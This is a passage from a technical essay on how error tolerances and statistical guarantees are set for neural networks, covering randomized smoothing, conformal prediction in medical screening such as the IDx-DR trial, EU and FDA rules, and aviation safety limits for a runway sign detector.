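Another way to choose δ is to use the size of the errors the network already makes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* when looking for *circuits*, which are parts of a network that reproduce the behavior of the whole. One of their networks, trained on the TaxiNet data set, takes a runway image and predicts a number used to steer a taxiing aircraft. Its root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, is 0.92.

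They required the circuit's output to stay within δ = 0.92 of the full network's output for every image within a small distance of a few chosen ones. They chose this value because a larger tolerance would let the circuit's output differ from the full network's by more than the full network's own typical error. Smaller tolerances required larger circuits, which kept an average of 7.75 of the network's eight filters at δ = 0.5, 6.82 at 0.92 and 6.32 at 1.2.

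The RMSE is a reasonable standard for comparing a circuit with its network, but the circuit's error can add to the network's. If the network is off by 0.92 and the circuit differs from it by another 0.92 in the same direction, the circuit is 1.84 from the truth. The tolerance is also loose for the images in this experiment, because Hadad and colleagues used only images on which the network's error was below 0.2. A circuit could add more than four times that error and still pass. They give δ without a unit, so it is hard to say what an error of 0.92 would mean for an aircraft on a taxiway.

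Using the RMSE to judge the network against the truth would be circular, since a worse network would get a larger tolerance. It would also produce absurd results. The largest error in a set is always at least as large as the RMSE, and they are equal only when all the errors are the same size. Consider two networks tested on 100 images:

| Network | Errors | RMSE, used as δ | Largest error | Result |
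|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 on 99 images, 1 on the other | 0.14 | 1 | fails |
| B | 5 on every image | 5 | 5 | passes |

Network A is better on every image, but only network B passes.

### Expected ranges for remaining life

The competition's Collins benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, comes closer to starting from the application. Its three networks use sensor readings to estimate the *remaining useful life* of an aircraft component, such as a bearing, pump or engine. Maintenance staff could use the estimate to decide when to inspect or replace the part.

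Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property. Robustness properties change between 2 and 16 of the inputs by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties shift inputs by 5% to 20%. "If-then" properties require the estimate to fall in an expected range when the sensor readings fall in certain ranges. For example, one might require an estimate below 100 hours when vibration is heavy and the temperature is high. An engineer can check such a rule against maintenance records, but not a threshold tuned against an attack. The competition report does not explain how Collins chose its ranges, so it is unclear whether they rest on such records.

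Even a well-founded range can accept bad estimates if the rule covers too many situations. For example, if parts with a certain set of readings have between 50 and 200 hours left, a rule that allows any estimate in that range would accept 190 hours for a part that will fail in 60. Narrowing the range to 100–150 hours would reject the correct estimate for that part. It is better to divide the readings into smaller groups with a narrower range for each, if there is enough data.

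Overestimates and underestimates also have different consequences. If a part has 100 hours left, an estimate of 60 leads to an early replacement, while an estimate of 140 could leave it in service until it fails. A single δ of 40 hours would allow both. Separate limits, such as 40 hours too low but only 5 hours too high, would suit the application better and be no harder to write as a property.

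## Randomized smoothing: a robustness guarantee that holds with a stated probability

The verifiers in the earlier sections work through a network layer by layer, which gets harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works with a network of any size or design. However, its guarantee applies to a modified classifier and holds with a stated probability instead of with certainty.

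### A majority vote over noisy copies

The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify an image, it adds normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The *smoothed classifier* g returns the class that f is most likely to pick for a noisy copy.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f picks the majority class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g returns that class for every input closer to the image than

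R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius R is about 1.16. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 allows one value to change by all 255 steps, 100 values by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each.

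The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to f. Suppose the input is a single number x, and f returns class B for x between 0.1 and 0.2 and class A everywhere else. At x = 0, f is robust only up to a distance of 0.1. With σ = 0.5, about 92.4% of noisy copies of x = 0 get class A, so the formula certifies g within a radius of about 0.72. But g returns A for every x, because no input has more than 8% of its noisy copies in the narrow B region. The certified radius can therefore be far smaller than the true one. Smoothing also removes the B region, which makes g less accurate if those inputs belong to B.

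A developer who certifies g and then deploys f to save time has no guarantee at all.

### Why the formula holds

An attacker who changes the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The majority class loses votes if the cloud moves into a region where f predicts another class. We know what share of the original cloud f assigns to the majority class, but not where the inputs it assigns to other classes lie, so we have to assume the worst arrangement.

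Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's movement, with every input beyond it in another class. If a share p of the cloud lies on the image's side of the boundary, the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that distance is 1.16. The majority class still gets 91% of the votes if the attacker moves the image 0.5 toward the boundary, and 63% if the attacker moves it 1. At 1.16, the vote is tied.

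No larger radius is possible without knowing more about f, because f might really have this flat boundary.

### From votes to a lower bound

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class, then count its votes among 100,000 new copies. They use new copies because if a class won the first count partly by luck, reusing those votes would overestimate p.

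The *Clopper–Pearson bound* turns the count into a lower limit on p. If k of n copies vote for the class, the bound is the value of p at which k or more votes would have probability α. Suppose 99,100 of 100,000 copies vote for the class and α = 0.001. The observed share is 0.991, the bound is about 0.990, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.16. With 991 votes from 1,000 copies, the observed share would be the same, but the bound would be about 0.977 and the radius about 1.0.

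When all n copies agree, the bound is the p for which pⁿ = α. This is the formula for a test without failures from the first section, with a vote for another class as the failure. It puts a ceiling on the radius however robust g really is:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing (α = 0.001) | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
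| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains and gives no certificate. For ordinary predictions, g needs only enough copies to identify the winner, but it also abstains when the vote counts for the two leading classes are too close. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues found that g abstained on 12% of predictions when it used 100 copies and 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the true majority, but may be able to make the vote close enough to force an abstention.

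### What α covers

If g is not robust at some radius around an image, unlucky noise can still lead the procedure to certify that radius, but with probability at most α, the statistical error level. The share of certificates that are false can be larger than α. Suppose that α is 0.001, that only 100 of 10,000 images are robust at the chosen radius, and that all 100 get certificates. Up to about 10 of the other 9,900 could also get one by luck, so about 9% of the certificates could be false.

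The risk is α in the worst case, and it comes close to α only for images whose true p is just below the required value. With 100,000 copies, an image whose true p is 0.98 has practically no chance of passing a test that requires 0.99.

The risk of error also grows with the number of certificates. Over 1,000 certificates at α = 0.001, the probability of at least one error could be as high as 63%. Cohen and colleagues give a correction for results on a whole test set, which for 500 images with 49% certified gives a lower limit of 48.0% at 99.9% confidence. The choice of images adds more uncertainty, since a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 points.

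Rerunning a failed certification until it passes invalidates the guarantee, because ten attempts can raise the risk to about 1%. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) solves this with *confidence sequences*, which keep the total risk below α even when the procedure checks the result after every new copy, so it can stop early. On CIFAR-10, deciding whether an image could be certified at a given radius took about 500 to 2,200 copies on average, depending on the radius.

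The usual value of α, 0.001, seems to be used out of habit. Cohen and colleagues used it with 100,000 noisy copies in most of their experiments and did not derive either number. Voráček calls these two values standard practice. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) keeps α = 0.001 for consistency with earlier work, but with only 10,000 copies.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which extends a deterministic method to networks with a billion parameters, argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more copies. The concern about the rate is reasonable for a system that certifies millions of images, but the paper overstates how many more copies are needed. When all the copies agree, reducing α from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the number needed to certify the same radius.

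A developer could therefore derive α from the application. Setting α to 1 in 100 million is enough to certify a million images with at most a 1% chance of any false certificate. With 100,000 copies, this lowers the ceiling on the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.56σ.

### ImageNet from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defense that had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. The table compares the results of Cohen and colleagues with two from 2025. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a network to produce matching internal representations of an image at different noise levels. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, reran an older method in which a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier classifies it. The guarantee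 still holds because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as f.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Lei and colleagues, largest model | Diffusion method with σ = 0.5, rerun by Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guarantee) | 67% | 77.4% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.0% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 40.0% | 34.8% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 32.6% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 25.0% | not reported |

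The zero in the last column is due to the ceiling on the radius. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 1.6.

The improvement since 2019 is large, but the ranking of the two newer methods at small radii is unclear. Lei and colleagues tested 500 images, so differences of one or two percentage points could be due to chance. When they ran the diffusion method themselves, they certified 41.4% of images at radius 1, while Sun and colleagues certified 52.4% with a larger classifier. As of May 2026, diffusion methods still led the ImageNet comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), which proposes a less accurate method that runs 9 to 12 times faster.

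### Lost accuracy, slow certification and many pixels

The 2019 column uses the best σ for each radius, so its figures come from more than one classifier. The classifier that certified 19% of images at radius 2 used σ = 1 and classified only 44% of images correctly when no guarantee was required. More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image.

Sun and colleagues reduce this conflict by choosing σ separately for each image. Their proof requires σ to stay the same throughout the certified region, since otherwise an attacker could change the noise level as well as the image. They therefore use a second smoothed classifier to pick σ, and certify its choice too. Each certificate gets half of α, so the total risk stays at 0.001. On ImageNet, one such system was 74.0% accurate without a guarantee and certified 48.0% of images at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, certification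 took about 60% longer than with ordinary smoothing.

Certification is slow because the network must run on each noisy copy of the image. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019. The largest model of Lei and colleagues took 101 seconds on newer hardware, and one diffusion method took 52 minutes. Ordinary predictions are much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 copies in 2019, so a developer can certify a test set in advance and only run predictions in use. But new images then have no certificates of their own.

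*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. The method approximates the distribution of the network's answers under noise and samples from that approximation instead of running the network on every noisy copy of the input. The Clopper–Pearson bound then covers only the sampling error, so the certificate also depends on how accurate the approximation is.

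Smoothing also does badly when the guarantee has to cover a small change to every pixel, as in the earlier section on image classification. Changing each of d values by ε produces a total change of length ε√d. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so covering ε = 2/255 requires a radius of about 3.0, at which Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of images. Covering 8/255 requires a radius of 12.2, and certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

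Other kinds of noise don't remove the problem. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions negative results about smoothing. The best known show that the largest per-pixel change that smoothing can certify must shrink as the number of pixels grows.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image's height and width double, the classifier can first average each two-by-two block of pixels, which allows σ and the certified radius to double too. This argument holds for changes of a fixed total length. But the total length of a given per-pixel change also doubles, so the per-pixel guarantee stays the same.

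### A small fraction of bad inputs is weaker than none

Sampling can also estimate how often random changes to an input fool the original network. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) traces this measure to Webb and colleagues, who defined it as the probability that a random change within a region makes a wrong class score at least as high as the right one. A guarantee then sets an upper limit on this probability. According to *PRBench* (2025), this is more practical than worst-case robustness because many applications only need the risk to be small enough.

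The same votes can support both kinds of guarantee. Suppose the base classifier f classifies all 100,000 noisy copies of an image correctly. At α = 0.001, we can conclude that f misclassifies at most 0.007% of such copies, which is a guarantee about f that allows exceptions. From the same votes and at the same α, we can also conclude that no change shorter than 3.81σ alters the answer of the smoothed classifier g. This guarantee allows no exceptions, but it applies to g rather than f.

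The exceptions matter when an attacker chooses the input. A classifier for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, might add the changes to some values, subtract the changes to the others, and switch class if the total exceeds 320ε. If each value changes at random by up to ε, the total has a standard deviation of 32ε. A switch would then require a total ten standard deviations from the mean, which has a probability below 1 in 10²¹, so sampling would never find one. An attacker who knows which changes are added and which are subtracted can change every value by ε/8 in the right direction, which is a single step of 1/255 when ε = 8/255. The total is then 384ε, and the class switches.

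Randomized smoothing would still reveal this weakness. The classifier has two classes and a flat boundary, and Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged and that the formula gives its exact robust radius, apart from sampling error. Here that radius is about 0.18, which is shorter than the attack's length of 0.22. With σ = 0.25, about 23% of noisy copies would get the wrong class even before the attack.

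When input changes come from sensor noise rather than an attacker, a limit on the fraction of changes that alter the prediction can be the better guarantee. It applies to the network as deployed, needs no vote for each prediction, and can reduce accuracy less. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for some classes of problem, if even an arbitrarily small fraction of violations is allowed, robustness can be achieved with no more training data than ordinary learning needs and almost no loss of accuracy. But a limit estimated with independent noise on each pixel may not hold for a camera whose noise forms stripes.

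## Medical screening: fixing an error rate and meeting it on average

Doctors who screen patients want to know what fraction of sick patients the software will miss and what fraction of healthy patients it will refer to a specialist unnecessarily. A robustness radius around a photograph is of little use to them. Because both error rates are defined over patients, a clinical trial can measure them, and a developer can adjust a network to reach a chosen rate.

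### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR checks photographs taken at a primary care office for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. If it detects "more than mild" disease, the patient should see an eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized to work without a clinician interpreting the images.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the manufacturer-funded trial behind that decision. At ten US clinics, the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Expert readers graded a second, more detailed set of photographs, and the researchers treated these grades as the truth. Of the 900 participants, 819 had both an expert grade and an IDx-DR result.

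| | Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease that the system detects) | Specificity (share of patients without it that the system clears) |
|---|---|---|
| Value the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Count | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Main estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The paper's abstract compares the results with goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, which the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* record, calls performance thresholds. But the statistical test was against 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity, with a 2.5% chance of a false pass on each. The trial showed that specificity is above 82.5%, since its whole confidence interval is, but not that sensitivity is above 85%, since a true sensitivity of 83% would also fit the data.

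The goals were mainly for planning. If the true sensitivity is 85%, a trial with 149 diseased patients has about an 85% chance of ruling out a sensitivity of 75%. To have the same chance of ruling out 85% when the true sensitivity is 87.2%, the trial would have needed roughly 2,300 diseased patients rather than the 198 it had.

Abràmoff and colleagues justify the goals in one phrase, as "reflecting anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements". They do not derive the goals from the harm caused by a missed case. They mention earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard, and note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes checked on schedule. This is a decent argument that a system with 85% sensitivity would improve on current care, though the trial did not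 compare the system with ophthalmologists.

The misses were also mostly of the milder kind. IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight.

Forty people had no expert grade, and if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues give a lower confidence limit of 76.7% for this worst case, which still rules out 75%. However, a simple binomial calculation for a group of that size gives a limit of almost exactly 75%. Another 33 people had photographs too poor for the system to use, and ten of them had the disease. According to the FDA's summary, clinics should retest or refer such patients, so those with the disease count as missed only if the clinic does neither.

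### Trading missed disease against false alarms

A screening network gives each patient a score, and the clinic refers everyone at or above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Suppose a developer is choosing among three cut-offs, 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, and missing one sick patient is as bad as 20 false alarms.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
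|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 60% | 2 | 360 | 400 |
| Middle | 90% | 85% | 10 | 135 | 335 |
| High | 75% | 95% | 25 | 45 | 545 |

The middle cut-off is best if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, and it remains best for any figure between six and 28. Moving to the low cut-off prevents eight misses but adds 225 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is as bad as 28 false alarms or more. Moving to the high cut-off removes 90 false alarms but adds 15 misses, which is worthwhile only if a miss is as bad as six false alarms or fewer.

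The best cut-off also depends on how common the disease is. If only 20 patients in 1,000 have it, the three totals are 400, 187 and 149, and the high cut-off is best. A cut-off worked out in a specialist clinic can therefore cause far too many false alarms in general screening.

If the score were the true probability q of disease, no table would be needed. Referral would be the better choice whenever 20q > 1 − q, or when q is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). Model scores are often not true probabilities, so developers usually have to measure the errors at each cut-off.

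In the IDx-DR trial, about 19% of participants had the disease, not counting those recruited for their high blood sugar. Among 1,000 such patients, the system would miss about 25 cases and raise about 75 false alarms. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that a false alarm does limited harm because a specialist examines the patient before any treatment, but they don't quantify this harm.

AEYE-DS, a later product for the same disease, had different goals. According to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* record, its 2022 authorization rested on a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, and it achieved 93% and 91% in a study of 531 people. If 200 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, a system that only just met these goals would miss six more of them and raise 36 fewer false alarms than one that only just met the earlier goals. It would be the better system only if a miss were less than six times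 as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to believe when the disease causes blindness. The difference in goals more likely reflects how well each company expected its product to perform. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) has since brought together three studies of AEYE-DS with over 1,200 patients.

### From scores to a rule with a known miss rate

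After choosing a miss rate p\*, a developer has to find the cut-off that achieves it. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, finds this cut-off using a *calibration set*, a collection of cases with known answers that the network was not trained on.

Suppose p\* is 0.05 and the calibration set contains 199 patients with confirmed disease. The developer sorts their scores from lowest to highest and puts the cut-off at the tenth lowest. The rule then misses nine of the 199.

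Now a new patient with the disease arrives. If she is exchangeable with the other 199, her score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 200 (ignoring ties). The rule misses her only if her score is among the ten lowest, and the probability of that is

(9 + 1)/200 = 0.05.

A tenth miss in the calibration set would raise the probability to 11/200, which is too high, so the rule may miss at most nine.

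Even a network that gave out random scores would miss only 5% of diseased patients under this procedure, but it would refer 95% of the healthy ones. The rule needs at least 19 calibration patients to meet the guarantee without referring everyone, and with exactly 19 it must not miss any of them.

When there are several possible diagnoses, conformal prediction returns the set of all diagnoses whose scores pass the cut-off. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the true diagnosis.

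Some errors come in degrees. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has a maximum B and never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. If L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on the calibration cases, the developer chooses the least cautious setting for which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B)/(n + 1) ≤ p\*.

For simple misses, B is 1, and this is the calculation above. The extra B is the largest loss the new case could have, used because its actual loss is not yet known.

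To see why the expected loss is then at most p\*, suppose we knew the new case's loss. We could choose the least cautious setting whose average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most p\*. The new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at that setting is also at most p\*. The real procedure uses the largest possible loss for the new case, so its setting is at least as cautious, and extra caution can't increase the loss.

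Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a network that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the network left out, and p\* was 0.1. They randomly split the images into 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing, and did this 1,000 times. The average loss was 0.0987, just under the limit.

The condition that caution never increases the loss excludes some quantities a clinic might care about, such as the share of referred patients who turn out to be healthy. That share can rise or fall as the cut-off moves. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses the plain method can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) covers some of these losses by requiring *stability* instead, which roughly means that adding one case to the calibration data hardly changes the result.

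### One clinic has one calibration set

In the polyp experiment, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0114 across random divisions of the data. If the losses were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of them exceeded the limit of 0.1. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the average over calibration sets, but a hospital normally calibrates its system once and then uses it on thousands of patients.

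For the rule with 199 patients and nine misses, the true miss rate averages 5% and has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. About one calibration set in ten produces a rule that misses more than 7% of diseased patients. With 1,999 patients and 99 misses, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points.

A developer can instead limit the probability α that the rule is worse than p\*, using the same kind of bound on a proportion as randomized smoothing does. This means allowing fewer misses in calibration:

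| Misses allowed among 199 patients | Average true miss rate | Probability that the rule misses more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5% | 46% |
| 5 | 3% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For α = 0.05, the rule may therefore miss four patients instead of nine. The lower cut-off will raise more false alarms. The smallest usable calibration set also grows, from 19 patients to 59.

*Learn-Then-Test* is a more general method with the same kind of guarantee. For each candidate cut-off, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above p\*, and keeps only the cut-offs where it rejects that hypothesis. *Semantic segmentation of light-toned veins in multimodal ChemCam data* uses the example of a missed tumor to explain why such methods are needed, though its images are of rocks on Mars. Learn-Then-Test does not include a way to choose p\* or α.

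### Some patients do worse than the average

A method can meet its target on average and still make too many errors where they do the most harm. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of too little coverage for melanoma, which is rare and dangerous, and more than necessary for ordinary moles. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a large US database, standard conformal prediction reached its overall coverage target of 90% but had lower coverage in several clinically important groups. Several existing methods raised coverage in those groups by returning much larger sets of possible answers, which are less useful to a doctor.

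The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level* does this for every combination of bacterium, antibiotic and true answer, so a low error rate on treatable infections can't offset a high one on resistant infections. But when groups are small, the miss rate varies widely from one group's rule to another's. With 19 patients in a group and p\* = 0.05, the miss rate averages the intended 5%, but its standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points, and about one group in seven will get a rule with a miss rate above 10%.

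*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports this problem in predictions of the course of Alzheimer's disease. Calibrating one rare group separately produced a range as little as a fifth of the usual width, and it missed too many of the true values. A method that fits all the groups together avoided this but gave wider ranges than necessary. The paper's own method reached the same coverage with ranges up to about 35% narrower. None of these methods helps a group that nobody defined, which is a reason to examine individual misses as well as the rates.

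### When new patients differ from the calibration patients

Exchangeability is a strong assumption in medicine, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and practices. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* calibrated a classifier for types of pancreatic cancer on some groups of patients and tested it on another. The target was 95% coverage, but none of the four conformal methods exceeded about 85%, including one with a correction for differences between the groups.

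IDx-DR shows a similar risk. An almost identical system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, but IDx-DR's sensitivity in the trial was 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons, including photographs taken by clinic staff after four hours of training and a stricter standard for what counted as disease. If the developers had calibrated a cut-off on the laboratory data to miss 3% of cases, it might have missed about 13% in use, and the conformal calculation would not have detected the increase. The FDA's authorization reduces this risk somewhat by allowing only one model of camera. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* also warns that the performance of retinal AI can vary with the camera and the population.

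A less obvious mistake is to treat related samples as separate cases. Like consecutive camera frames, cells from one microscope slide are not independent, because they share a patient, stain and lighting. *PathoSafe*, a 2026 paper on detecting pathogens, calibrated a guarantee on individual cells, then split the data again so that no slide appeared on both sides of the split. The guarantee held in only 20% of the new splits. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* makes the same point about recordings. If a clinic will use the system on patients, the calibration set has to consist of patients, with several coughs from one person counted as one case.

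A coverage check can make conformal prediction look better than it is, because it tests only whether the prediction set contains the right answer. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the prediction sets with lists of plausible diagnoses from the several experts who labeled each image. The sets also contained diagnoses that no expert would have listed.

Small shortfalls are less concerning. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports coverage of 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. The random choice of calibration and test images could easily explain gaps this small. The paper sensibly concludes that the result doesn't refute the method, but also doesn't justify claiming that the evaluation met its targets.

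### What regulators require

US rules for retinal screening software set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. According to the Innolitics record, a manufacturer must measure both, along with the probability that a positive or negative result is correct, under realistic conditions of use and give a confidence interval for each. The statistical analysis may not treat several images from one patient as independent without good reason. The manufacturer proposes goals, and the FDA decides whether those goals and the results are good enough for that product.

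The European Union's AI Act is even less specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Manufacturers must declare the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and protected against adversarial examples where appropriate. It sets no value for p\*, α or ε. A single number would make little sense for a law that covers both cancer screening and the sorting of job applications, but "appropriate" leaves the manufacturer to propose and defend a figure.

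The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the original timetable, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. A system already on the market when its date arrives has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

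Most medical AI will be subject to the duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow category is likely to escape them, namely devices whose makers may certify them without an outside body. The industry wanted AI in medical devices to be regulated only under the existing medical device rules, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) complains that industrial AI got an exemption while medical devices did not. They may still get one, because a separate Commission proposal from December 2025, described by the law firm Osborne Clarke, would apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

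Technical standards are supposed to make the duties more concrete, and a system that meets them will count as complying with the law. The standards bodies have missed two deadlines. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) page, updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Under the Act, the Commission should also encourage better ways of measuring accuracy, so the standards may well specify how to calculate a miss rate without setting a maximum.

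## Runway sign detection: deriving the allowed miss rate from a safety objective

Civil aviation authorities publish limits on how often a failure may occur, depending on how much harm it does, whereas medical regulators mostly leave manufacturers to propose an acceptable error rate. Engineers divide the aviation limits among the parts of the aircraft. If one part is a neural network, the same division should produce its failure limit p\*.

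*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the allowed miss rate for a network that looks for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The derivation starts from a safety objective of one failure in 1,000 flight hours and ends up allowing the network to miss the sign in one video frame out of ten.

### How severity sets the limit

Engineers list the ways in which a function could fail and classify each by its worst credible effect. Each class has a limit on the average probability of failure, which Pai calls a *quantitative safety objective*. These are the usual figures for large aircraft:

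| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

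The strictest limit comes from accident records. When regulators set it, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, so each could occur at most once per billion flight hours. Regulators acknowledge in the official guidance that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. Even so, few of the thresholds in the earlier sections are so clearly connected to actual harm.

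The limit for minor failures matters less in practice, because manufacturers don't usually have to show by calculation that they meet it. Pai's example is therefore most useful as a trial of a method that manufacturers would need for functions whose failure is more dangerous.

### Why software gets a level instead of a rate

Hardware wears out, so engineers can estimate how often a part will fail from records of similar parts. Conventional software fails only because of mistakes in its design or code, and the same input produces the same failure every time. Pai explains that the aviation guidelines for software deliberately use a *development assurance level* instead of failure probabilities. The level determines how thoroughly developers must look for mistakes and correct them. The main software standard, DO-178C, has 26 objectives for level D and 71 for level A.

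This approach works less well for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace an individual weight back to a written requirement. Another standard check is whether the tests have run every part of the program, but a single test can run every neuron in a neural network, so passing this check reveals almost nothing.

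A trained network is as deterministic as other software, but its developers expect it to get some inputs wrong and can't fix each mistake separately. Pai therefore gives the network a failure limit as well as a level, and defines its failure probability as in the first section.

### From flight hours to a single sign

Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues had already analyzed the example, an emergency braking system, in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). A camera on the aircraft films the area ahead, a network detects "no entry" signs, and a controller warns the crew if the aircraft is about to enter a restricted area. The system can also brake, but Pai considers only the warning. Pilots are supposed to watch for signs themselves, so the warning is a second layer of protection and its failure counts as minor.

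The next step uses a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. If several independent causes have to occur together, their probabilities multiply. If any one cause is enough, the probabilities roughly add up, so engineers can divide the limit among the causes. That is the case here, because a fault in the network, the controller, the cockpit warning system or other hardware is enough on its own.

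The limit of 10⁻³ per hour comes to 4 × 10⁻³ over an average flight of four hours. Dmitriev and colleagues gave the detector a tenth of that, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. They assumed that an aircraft meets two of these signs per flight, which leaves

4 × 10⁻⁴ / 2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

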